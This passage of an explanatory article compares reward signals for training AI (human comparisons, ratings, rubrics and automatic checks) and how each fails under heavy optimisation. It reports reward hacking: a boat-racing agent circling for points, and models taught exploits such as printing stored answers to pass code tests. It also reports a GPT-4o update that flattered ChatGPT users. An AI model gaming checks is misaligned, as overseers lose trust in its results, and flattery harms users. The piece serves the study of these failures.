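| vel_act | Each joint's motor command times its angular velocity, added up | How hard the motors drive the joints in the direction they are already moving |
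| backslide | Minus the torso's horizontal velocity | Speed of backward travel |

Most of the reward comes from rotation. Each step of the simulation lasts 0.008 seconds, so the values of backroll over one full backward turn add up to 2π/0.008, or about 785, however fast the robot turns. The terms in brackets increase this total if the robot is high up, drives its joints hard or travels backwards. At the robot's standing height of 1.25 metres, the height term alone raises the total to about 1,080. The formula multiplies backroll by the sum in brackets, so hopping without rotating gets no reward.

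The formula has no term for landing upright, and in principle the robot could earn points by rocking without completing a flip. If it swung back half a turn while the brackets equalled 2, then forward half a turn while they equalled 1.4, it would gain about 236 points.

Instead, a person compared about 900 pairs of clips, which took less than an hour. Meanwhile, the agent collected about 70 hours of simulated experience. The clips contain between 30 and 60 minutes of footage in total, so the person saw about 1% of what the agent did. The agent learned to backflip, land upright and repeat. The hand-written formula also produced a backflip, but OpenAI called that one "a lot less elegant".

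Christiano and colleagues made the comparisons themselves, and OpenAI's team judged the elegance of the results. Nobody ran a blind test with outside judges. The two hours also reflect one team's experience with one formula, so the time saved is only a rough guide to other tasks.

Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, provide a small outside test. They trained one agent on the 2017 team's backflip formula and another on comparisons. For a third, a person watched clips of the agent beside matching clips from a video of a backflip and rated their similarity from 1 to 5. The researchers counted the flips by hand:

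| Training signal | Human answers | Points under the formula | Backflips in 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written formula | None | 19,860 | 2 |
| Comparisons | 350 | 2,064 | 1 |
| Video and similarity ratings | 350 | 3,365 | 2 |

This is weak evidence about which signal is best, because the agents did so few flips and the comparison agent had far fewer answers than the 900 used in 2017. Two agents did two flips each, but one scored six times as many points. Two full turns add about the same amount of backroll for any robot, so most of the difference must come from the terms in brackets or from partial turns. The formula is therefore a poor measure of how many backflips an agent did, even though it can train an agent to do them.

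The video in that test showed the agent trained on the formula, so the video method still needed someone to write the formula. Gandhi and colleagues then used a YouTube video of a person doing a backflip, and the robot learned to flip from that video and 365 ratings.

The backflip turned out to be possible to specify, though tedious. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) uses a reward function by Christiano and colleagues as the hidden score for a simulated judge of backflips. A double backflip is harder to specify, because whether the robot should keep turning depends on how many turns it has already made. *Preference Transformer* (2023) trained an agent to do one using 300 human answers and a reward model that takes earlier steps into account. An agent whose reward depended only on the current moment failed to learn it. OpenAI's formula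 also scores one moment at a time, though a programmer could add a turn counter.

### One leg, two legs and a car that won't overtake

An untrained robot mostly twitches, so a person can't easily tell which of two clips is closer to a backflip. *PEBBLE* (2021) has the agent explore before anyone compares clips. During this stage, the agent gets a temporary reward for reaching situations unlike those it has already visited, so the first clips show varied movements. Whenever the reward model changes, the method recalculates the rewards for all the agent's past experience so that the agent can keep learning from it. Hopper learned a backflip from 50 comparisons instead of 900. With 200 comparisons, a four-legged robot learned to wave whichever front leg the trainer chose. The researchers again acted as the judges.

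Comparisons can also correct a written reward. A simulated walking robot earned the maximum score on a standard benchmark while using only one leg, because the benchmark's formula didn't penalise this. After 200 comparisons, the robot walked on both legs. Christiano and colleagues also used 800 comparisons to train a different robot, Half-Cheetah, to move forward on one leg, which took under an hour. A reward for forward speed would not distinguish between wanted and unwanted one-legged movement.

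The Enduro agent took 4 million frames of play to learn to drive level with other cars, a goal that conflicts with the game's score. The game awards points for passing cars, so an agent that stays level with them would score as low as a beginner. Better training on the score would only have made the agent overtake more.

A programmer who could read the other cars' positions from the console's memory could probably have written a reward for this too. The comparisons saved the work of finding those positions and deciding how to combine them. The one-legged run and the car have no independent measure of success, only the researchers' videos and descriptions.

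### Summaries

Language tasks give stronger evidence, partly because the obvious automatic score is poor. Researchers have often graded summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. If the person wrote "Snow grounded our flight", then "Snow never grounded our flight", which contains all the same words but means the opposite, would get a higher score than "We couldn't fly because of the weather", which is nearly right but shares none of them.

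In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The models first learned to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Labellers then compared pairs of summaries, judging how faithfully each one would convey the post to someone who couldn't read it. The researchers fitted a reward model to these judgements, used it to train the language models further, and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

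People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times the size, trained only to imitate, to the users' own 43% of the time. A preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still, and labellers gave 45% of its summaries the top mark of 7 out of 7. They gave that mark to 20% of the summaries from an imitation model of the same size and to 23% of the users' own.

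Some of this improvement came from the trained models writing longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. Length accounted for about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's lead over the imitation model. After a correction for length, people still preferred the trained model's summaries to the users' own about 65% of the time, about five percentage points less than before.

The learned reward also predicted people's preferences better than ROUGE. When labellers compared two summaries from the imitation models, ROUGE gave the higher score to the one they preferred about 57% of the time. On the better summaries from the models trained on comparisons, ROUGE did no better than chance, while the reward models still matched people's choices 62% of the time.

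Stiennon and colleagues also tested each measure as a target. They generated several summaries of a post, kept the one with the highest score, and asked people to judge it. As they chose from more summaries, quality rose and then fell with both ROUGE and the reward models, but with ROUGE it peaked earlier and at a much lower level.

The reward model learned more than surface features. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger model scored the original higher 97% of the time. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When a labeller had improved a summary by making it shorter, the model scored the improved version higher 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

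The study's imitation models copied whatever Reddit users had written, good or bad, while the comparisons took thousands of hours of supervised work by trained labellers. The gap might have been smaller if those labellers had spent the same hours writing excellent summaries for a model to imitate. Stiennon and colleagues say they couldn't afford to test this.

### Following instructions

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same approach to almost anything a customer might ask for, including tasks that, unlike summarization, have no source text to check the output against. Nearly half the prompts were requests to generate text, such as a short story about a bear at the beach. Only 8% involved classification, extracting information or answering questions from a given text, where a program could often check the answer.

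Forty contractors wrote example responses, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked the model's responses to 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Reinforcement learning then trained the model on 31,000 prompts with no human answers. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, came in three sizes. Labellers preferred the responses of the smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples.

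GPT-3 had never been trained as an assistant, so those figures combine the effects of the demonstrations and the rankings. Comparing InstructGPT with the model trained only on demonstrations better isolates the effect of the rankings, and InstructGPT won that comparison 73% of the time. Models fine-tuned on two large collections of public language tasks beat the demonstration-only model just 27% and 30% of the time, which suggests that existing datasets were a poor substitute for training on customers' requests.

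Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original group did, so the model had learned more than a few contractors' tastes. But preference was both the training signal and the main test, and results on other measures were mixed. On tasks where answers should use only the information supplied, InstructGPT added made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Its measured social bias didn't improve. It also got worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, until the researchers mixed some of GPT-3's original training data back in.

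### Automatic checks for mathematics and code

Since 2024, much of the reinforcement learning for language models has moved to tasks where a program can score the answer. The program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known one, or runs tests on code. Lambert credits the 2024 Tülu 3 project with naming this approach "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", and DeepSeek's R1 model with making it popular in 2025. He says developers still use human preferences, but that work now changes more slowly and gets less of the industry's attention.

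An automatic check works much like a game score. It needs no human time per answer, so developers can keep training with it for as long as they can pay for computers. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters, took about 28 days on 224 graphics processors, and that performance was still rising when the developers had to stop.

Lambert describes these rewards as exact, unlike a reward model, which approximates what people want. But they are exact only about what the program checks. A correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning, and code can pass every test but fail on a case the tests don't cover. How closely the check matches the goal depends on the person who wrote the check, as with the points in an Atari game.

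Comparisons add little where a good check exists. Yu tested agents in a small grid world that gives a reward only for reaching a goal. Agents trained on comparisons reached the goal in every run, but learned no measurably faster than agents trained on the reward itself. Both signals are also weak on hard problems. If all eight attempts fail, a pass-or-fail check gives them the same reward, so the agent can't learn which came closest to succeeding. A judge could in principle rank the failures, but Yu's AI judge did worst in these cases.

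### Tournaments for images and research

For pictures, essays and long research tasks, developers often use a trained model as the judge. The simplest method is to score each attempt separately. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), which presents a method for training image generators, describes how this can exaggerate small differences between scores. Suppose four images for the same prompt score 0.701, 0.702, 0.703 and 0.704. GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so the advantages become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would produce the same advantages. Differences that may be only noise therefore affect training as much as real ones. Generators trained on scores also learned to exploit the scoring model's biases, and with one popular scoring model the images became over-saturated.

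Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with each image's win rate against the others in its group. This alone doesn't remove the magnification. If the judge picks a winner in every pair and its choices are consistent, the four images win 100%, 67%, 33% and 0% of their comparisons, and GRPO turns these win rates into the same four advantages as before. The benefit must come from a more reliable ranking, or from ties or inconsistent choices between equally good images.

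The argument for Pref-GRPO is that judges rank images of similar quality more reliably when they compare them directly. Yu's results with near-ties give less support for this. A different kind of judge might do better on images, but a developer would need to test this before relying on it.

*ArenaRL* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents that carry out open-ended tasks over many steps. The judge considers how each agent went about the task as well as its final answer. It scores two attempts side by side, and the higher score wins. In the most thorough version, the judge compares every attempt with every other. This takes so many matches that *ArenaRL* mainly uses it as a standard for evaluating tournaments with fewer matches. A knockout needs far fewer, but half of the attempts lose in the first round and finish with identical records. If the two best attempts face each other in that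 round, the second best gets no more credit than the worst.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a written list of what a good answer should contain. An AI judge checks the answer against each item, and the reward is the weighted share of the items it satisfies:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here c_k is 1 if the answer satisfies item k and 0 if it doesn't, and w_k is the item's weight. Suppose a rubric for research reports gives 5 points for reaching the correct main finding, 3 for giving a source for every claim and 2 for stating what remains uncertain. A report with the right finding and full sourcing but no mention of uncertainty gets 8 of the 10 points, a score of 0.8. One that has full sourcing and states what remains uncertain, but gets the finding wrong, scores 0.5. A pairwise comparison would record only that the first report is better, while the rubric also gives the size of the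 difference, which depends on the weights its designer chose.

Rubrics weaken the claim that tasks like these can't be specified, because people can write down part of the goal before comparing anything. Stiennon and colleagues chose summarisation because they thought its quality was hard to measure without human judgement, but they could still name three things that make a summary good: it covers the important points, states them accurately and reads well on its own. Their labellers rated summaries on each. The contractors who compared clips of Atari games also worked from a written list of good and bad events.

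In Yu's spacecraft experiment, agents were supposed to finish on the left of the pad. Yu's formula subtracted 80 points from any attempt that ended on the right without crashing. Agents learned the requirement more reliably from an AI judge that was given it as a written instruction, so nobody had to choose a number of points. But agents trained on the formula landed far more often.

A rubric still needs a judge for any item that a program can't check. "Gives a source for every claim" is fairly easy to verify, but "makes a convincing argument" takes the same kind of judgment as a comparison, applied to one item at a time. The rubric can also leave out something important, and an answer that lacks it still gets full marks. Once every answer in a group satisfies every item, they all receive the same reward and training on that prompt stops, even if one is much better written and a judge comparing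 them could pick it out.

A rubric can therefore make a task partly specifiable, depending on how much of what they value people can list in advance. Seeing examples can help them add to the list. Someone who rejects three reports for burying their conclusions can add "states the conclusion first". Written criteria can also make comparisons more consistent, as Feng and colleagues found with their AI judges.

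### Choosing between the signals

| Signal | Suits tasks where | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | A program can recognise a correct result | The program tests only part of the goal |
| Rubric | People can list most of what matters | Choosing weights, and missing items |
| Comparisons | People know better from worse when they see it | No sizes, and judges may respond to style |
| Ratings | Judges share a fixed standard | People use the scale differently |
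| Demonstrations | Someone can do the task well | The agent copies faults too |

A demonstration contains far more detail than a comparison because it shows the agent what to do at every step. But someone has to be able to perform the task, and Christiano and colleagues point out that people can't easily demonstrate how to control a robot with many joints and a body unlike their own. Imitation also doesn't distinguish serious mistakes from minor ones. Stiennon and colleagues explain that a model trained to reproduce human text gets no signal that inventing a fact is worse than choosing a different synonym. Developers often combine demonstrations with comparisons. In both the summary study and the instruction study, the models learned from demonstrations first so that their responses were good enough to be worth comparing.

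Ratings work better when the judge has a fixed reference, such as the backflip video that Gandhi and colleagues used. But the robot moved at random early in training, so most clips got a 1 for similarity to the video, and the researchers had to balance the training data so that the rare good clips weren't lost among the bad ones. A comparison could have recorded which of two poor attempts was better, provided the judge could see a difference.

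Many tasks need more than one signal. For a program that calculates income tax, tests can check the amounts, a grader can use a rubric to judge whether the error messages explain the problem, and a person can compare two working versions to decide which is easier to read. Averaging the three signals could rank a readable program with the wrong amounts above a correct one. The developer can avoid this by first rejecting programs that fail the tests, then asking for comparisons only between those that pass.

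## What happens when training pushes hard on each kind of signal

The longer an agent trains on a reward, the more likely it is to find behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. This can happen with a scoring rule that counts the wrong events, even if it counts them exactly, and more play won't correct the rule. A learned reward can be wrong about behaviour that no judge has seen, even if it is meant to measure the right thing, but extra data can correct those mistakes.

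### An exact score for the wrong goal

In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but players score only by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score. It found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored about 20% more than human players did on average, and more than it could have earned by completing the course normally.

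The score was accurate, since each target earned the points set by the rules. OpenAI had put the game in an internal benchmark because it assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Longer training would only have made the circling more efficient.

DeepMind (2020) calls the targets a shaping reward, while OpenAI describes them simply as the game's score. Either way, the targets lack the safeguard in Ng's shaping formula. Under that formula, without discounting, a boat would gain nothing from a lap that ended where it began.

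OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. That seems plausible, because anyone who watched the burning boat for half a minute would prefer a boat that was racing. But the judge would need clips long enough to show the loop, since a clip of one or two seconds might show only a boat hitting a target, which looks like good play.

A rule can also put every outcome in the right order and still train the wrong policy, because choosing between risky options also depends on the sizes of the rewards. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2022 result that, apart from trivial cases, this can be prevented only if the rule ranks all policies, not just all outcomes, in the same order as the true reward.

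Many language models now train on rules of this kind, such as tests for code. A program meant to sort any list could pass a test containing three fixed lists by recognising them and printing stored answers. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to study such exploits by teaching them to models. After making little progress with reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, then measured how well the training carried over to exploits the models hadn't seen. They tried four open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. The smallest missed many kinds of exploit and didn't seem capable enough to study further.

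The researchers taught these models to cheat, so the results show whether a model can find exploits, not how often ordinary training leads it to do so. They fit an older finding, which *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises, that more capable agents often get a higher score from a flawed reward than less capable ones and do worse at the real task.

### Endless rallies in Pong

The endless Pong rallies are an example of the other failure. They appeared when Christiano and colleagues collected every comparison at the start of training.

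This probably happened because an untrained Pong agent misses most balls, so the early clips showed many lost points and few won ones. A reward model trained on those clips can learn that letting the ball past is bad, but it gets little evidence about what is good. The policy then learns to return the ball. Once it can do that reliably, it plays long rallies that hardly appear in the database, and the reward model's estimate of how a rally compares with a winning shot is close to a guess.

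An endless rally scores 0 in the game, which is better than losing 21–0, so the agent had improved on untrained play before it got stuck. These runs used the simulated judge, which never makes a mistake, so better answers to the same questions wouldn't have helped. The missing information was about play that the agent hadn't yet produced.

Fresh comparisons supply that information. When the agent starts to rally, new clips show rallies and the occasional won point. The judge prefers the won point, and the refitted reward model changes what the policy learns next. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to give feedback during reinforcement learning, rather than all of it in advance. But if the judge makes the same mistake every time, as the person watching the robot hand from one camera did, fresh comparisons won't correct it.

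### Measuring over-optimisation

The Pong result shows that a learned reward can fail under training, but not how much training that takes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this with language models. Paying people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, the "gold reward", as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by picking the one it scored higher in each pair. The researchers kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

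They then optimised against each proxy using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n. In best-of-n, the language model writes n responses and the one with the highest proxy score is selected, which leaves the language model itself unchanged. As they optimised harder, they tracked both the proxy's score and the gold reward.

To put the amount of pushing on a scale, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the starting policy and the optimised one. For best-of-n it has a simple formula:

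$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Picking the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of 5.9, and picking the best of 60,000 gives 10.0. In both methods, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Simple formulas in d, the square root of the divergence, fitted the gain in gold reward well. The table gives these formulas and the peaks calculated from them.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
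|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold reward | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
| Distance d at the peak | α/2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/4β | β e^(α/β − 1) |
| Divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times that at the peak | 7.4 times that at the peak |

The numbers α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. For best-of-n, halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and the gain there. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000. It then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards.

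Larger reward models withstood optimization better. In reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for every size of proxy, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold reward, whereas using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

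Gao and colleagues suggest an interpretation of the two numbers. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus unrelated noise, with both normally distributed. Choosing a response for its high score then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variance of quality is three times that of noise, three quarters of the apparent gain is real. Under these assumptions, quality rises more slowly than the proxy's score but never falls. They attribute the fall to responses unlike those in the training data, where the patterns the proxy learned no longer hold. For example, a policy that pads its answers will eventually write ones far longer than any that people compared.

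They found that a penalty on divergence, a common safeguard, had about the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the best gold reward available at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the settings. Divergence is also a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning diverges far more than best-of-n for the same improvement. At equal proxy scores, the two methods are much more similar, and reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak gold reward.

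Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that skip the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and related methods, measuring quality by win rates as judged by GPT-4. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of responses changed the curve but didn't remove the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

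### Fresh comparisons over several rounds

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the benefit of fresh comparisons. Suppose training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Each round then covers d/k, and adding up the gains from all k rounds gives

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

With k rounds, the extra gain over a single round is βd ln k. Each new round adds less than the one before, with the second adding 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances can be added together.

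Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds, again with a large reward model in place of people. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, the large model compared the answers, and the researchers trained a new proxy and optimised a policy against it. After one round, the gold reward collapsed once the divergence passed about 200, and it fell below zero. After four rounds, with the policy restarted from its original version each time, the gold reward stayed positive at the same divergences. Gains began to level off after about three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained with every method the researchers tried.

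The best results came from training each new proxy on all the comparisons collected so far, which gave the fourth proxy four times as much data as the first. The extra data doesn't explain all of the improvement, because a version trained only on the latest comparisons had no more data than the first round and still did much better. So it matters which behaviour the comparisons cover as well as how many there are.

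Continuing from the previous round's policy worked badly. One such policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Better comparisons correct the reward model, but the policy may have lost the variety it needs to learn from the correction. The experiments used a small policy model of 410 million parameters and proxies of at most 160 million, so the pattern is more likely to apply to a large project than the number of rounds.

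### How much pushing the data can support

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a neat formula for the effect of extra comparisons. Four years later, Aouad and colleagues proposed one based on a simple statistical model. It assumes that the quality of possible responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m random responses is then about σ√(2 ln m) above average for large m. With M comparisons, people have judged at most 2M different responses, and in this model the data contain no information about the rest. However a developer uses the data, the policy can't do better on average than picking the best response that appears in the comparisons and suits the prompt.

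The permitted divergence, K, sets a separate limit of σ√(2K). Together they give

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here p is the share of responses that suit a given prompt. If p is 1%, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3σ and a million allow 4.5σ, so a hundred times as much data raises the maximum gain by a little over a third. The formula also suggests that each doubling of the comparisons supports about 0.7 more units of divergence, and that pushing beyond that risks over-optimisation.

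To test the dependence on data, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For each proxy, they found the n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n gave the highest gold reward. With their smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve based on √M explained 80% and a straight line 57%, so returns clearly diminish. The evidence for √(ln M) specifically is weaker, because a curve based on ln M explained 99.0% and fitted slightly better when the researchers added noise to that proxy's labels. They didn't train any policies or use human judges.

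Accuracy on held-out comparisons appears to be a less reliable way to choose a reward model than a 2022 result suggested. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under optimisation. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested AI judges that compare two short stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing, and others only named the winner. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a large reference judge on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained on the answer-only judges reached a higher peak in the reference judge's ratings.

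The average difference was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about two thirds of comparisons. The two kinds of judge had learned by different methods, so the experiment can't show that reasoning itself caused the difference. The researchers also trained policies on versions of one reasoning judge from several stages of its training. A version that was 79% accurate produced a better policy than a later version that was 82% accurate. A judge's accuracy on stories written by people doesn't determine how it will evaluate stories that a policy has learned to write for it.

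The effect of policy size also now looks more complicated. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both. In the 2026 experiments with a reasoning judge, a policy with 4 billion parameters peaked after about 320 training steps and one with 8 billion after about 130. With an answer-only judge, larger policies did better. The two studies don't strictly conflict, because one measured divergence and the other training steps, but a developer can't assume that a larger policy will be no harder to supervise.

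### A Go program trained on opinions

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in *RLHF is just barely RL* that learning from preferences is much weaker than learning from a real score. His example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that surpassed the best human Go players by training to win games. He imagined training it instead on the preferences of people who looked at two board positions and said which they liked better. Perhaps 100,000 of these answers would train a reward model to imitate their "vibe check", and the program would then learn to reach positions the model scored highly. Karpathy thought this would not have worked nearly as well.

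Both failures would probably occur. People's opinion of a position isn't the same as its chance of leading to a win, so the program would be trained toward the wrong goal. The reward model would also be wrong about positions that no one had compared. A game of Go lasts roughly 200 moves, so 100,000 comparisons, with two positions in each, cover at most about 1,000 games' worth of positions, and a program plays far more games than that in training. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, Karpathy said that developers can't run this kind of training on language models for long because the model quickly learns to game the reward.

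Karpathy's imagined program and AlphaGo both learn from comparisons, since only the winner counts in a game of Go. But Karpathy's judges give opinions on unfinished games, whereas the rules of Go decide who won a finished one. Asking the judges different questions would change the result.

If the judges kept comparing positions from the program's latest games, their answers would correct many of the reward model's mistakes about unfamiliar positions, as happened in Pong. They wouldn't correct mistaken beliefs that the judges share. The comparisons would also become less useful as the program improved, because people would find it harder to tell which of two strong positions was better. In Yu's theory, a judge who has a 55% chance of being right on any pair produces updates only a tenth as large on average as a perfect judge. The program might still overtake its judges, since a model that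 pools many people's answers can be more consistent than any one of them, but the comparisons would give it less and less information.

Suppose the judges compared two finished games and preferred the one that the program had won. To choose between a win and a loss, they would only need to count the score. Their answers would contain the same information as the real score, so Karpathy's objection would no longer apply. The program would get no feedback until the end of each game, but AlphaGo's reward had the same drawback. A program could also count the score, so nobody would need the judges.

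AlphaGo also had a network that evaluated unfinished positions, trained on which player went on to win. Human opinions could help with this evaluation. Using them in place of the real result would be dangerous, but the program could safely add them to it using Ng's shaping formula. This could speed up learning without changing which policy was best.

The thought experiment is a good argument against training for a long time on a fixed model of people's guesses about who is ahead, but a weaker one against comparisons in general. It also doesn't help with tasks that have no final result to count.

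Karpathy also claimed in the same post that nobody had yet convincingly shown "actual RL" on a language model in an open domain at scale. Training with automatic checks has since made much of that claim outdated. RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* now lists such training beside preference tuning as a standard part of training after the initial stage. The month-long Olmo run that Lambert describes was still improving when it stopped, unlike runs with a reward that fails if training goes on too long.

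How far his claim still holds depends on what counts as an open domain. Mathematics and code cover a wide range of problems, but each problem needs a known answer or a set of tests. Karpathy gave four examples of tasks where an objective reward seemed hard to define: summarising an article, answering a slightly ambiguous question about installing software, telling a joke, and rewriting Java code in Python. A developer can now check the rewritten code by running both versions on the same inputs. An agent could try the installation answer on a test machine, but that wouldn't settle what the user meant. Jokes and summaries still need a judge or a rubric. In a later report by The Decoder, a news site, Karpathy describes the main challenge as building a large and varied set of good environments where models can act and receive the results.

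### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

Most of the experiments above used a simulated judge. One of the best-documented failures with real users came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

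OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. The update that made its model more flattering added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and probably amplified the shift. In some cases the model's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse.

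A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 1 point more than a flattering one, while user feedback gives the flattering answer 3 points more. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the candid answer leads by 0.2 points. If they are 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and training pushes the model toward flattery. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published the weights.

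A thumbs-up rates a single response, so the user sees the flattering answer without a candid one beside it. Even so, the evidence suggests that comparisons would not have prevented the problem. OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users before the release, and its measures in such tests include preferences between two responses shown side by side. The results looked good overall. OpenAI's account doesn't separate them by measure, so the side-by-side results may have been less favourable than the rest, but they evidently didn't cause concern.

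This failure is more like the boat race than the Pong rallies. The buttons probably recorded accurately whether people liked an answer at the time, but OpenAI also wanted answers to be honest and good for the user. More button presses would have measured the same thing more precisely. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, and the company released the model because users in the trial liked it. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat such problems as a reason to block a release even when the numbers look good.

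### Stories trained on public votes

Public votes could give developers far more preference data than they can buy from paid labellers. The short-story experiments by Raychev and colleagues began with Reddit users' votes on stories that other users had written in answer to a prompt. The LitBench dataset pairs stories written for the same prompt and marks the one with more votes as the winner, after filtering for things like length and time of posting. These comparisons are inferred from separate votes on each story, because the voters didn't compare the two directly.

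The researchers trained the 32-billion-parameter reference judge on 21,000 of these pairs. It agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 pairs it hadn't seen. It then labelled more pairs of Reddit stories to train the smaller judges, which compared stories the policies wrote during training. A policy's reward therefore came from a judge trained on another model's labels rather than directly on Reddit users' votes.

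Training worked well by the reference judge's standard, and larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was bigger than the policy. But when the researchers read a sample of the stories, they found that one policy had settled on a template. With a policy and an answer-only judge of 4 billion parameters each, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak began with the same line.

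This repetition is hard to prevent because a judge sees only two stories at a time, both written for the same prompt. If both open with the policy's usual line, it gives the judge no reason to prefer either story. If only one does, the judge may like the line. The judge can't see that the policy has used the same opening for hundreds of other prompts, although anyone who read ten of the stories would notice. An automatic check could count repeated openings, but someone would have to think of adding it.

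It isn't clear whether people would agree with the reference judge about which policies were best. When a different and much larger AI judge compared stories from policies trained by the two kinds of judge, it preferred those from the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, about what chance would produce. The votes used in training came from people reading human-written stories, and neither they nor any other human readers have compared the policies' stories.
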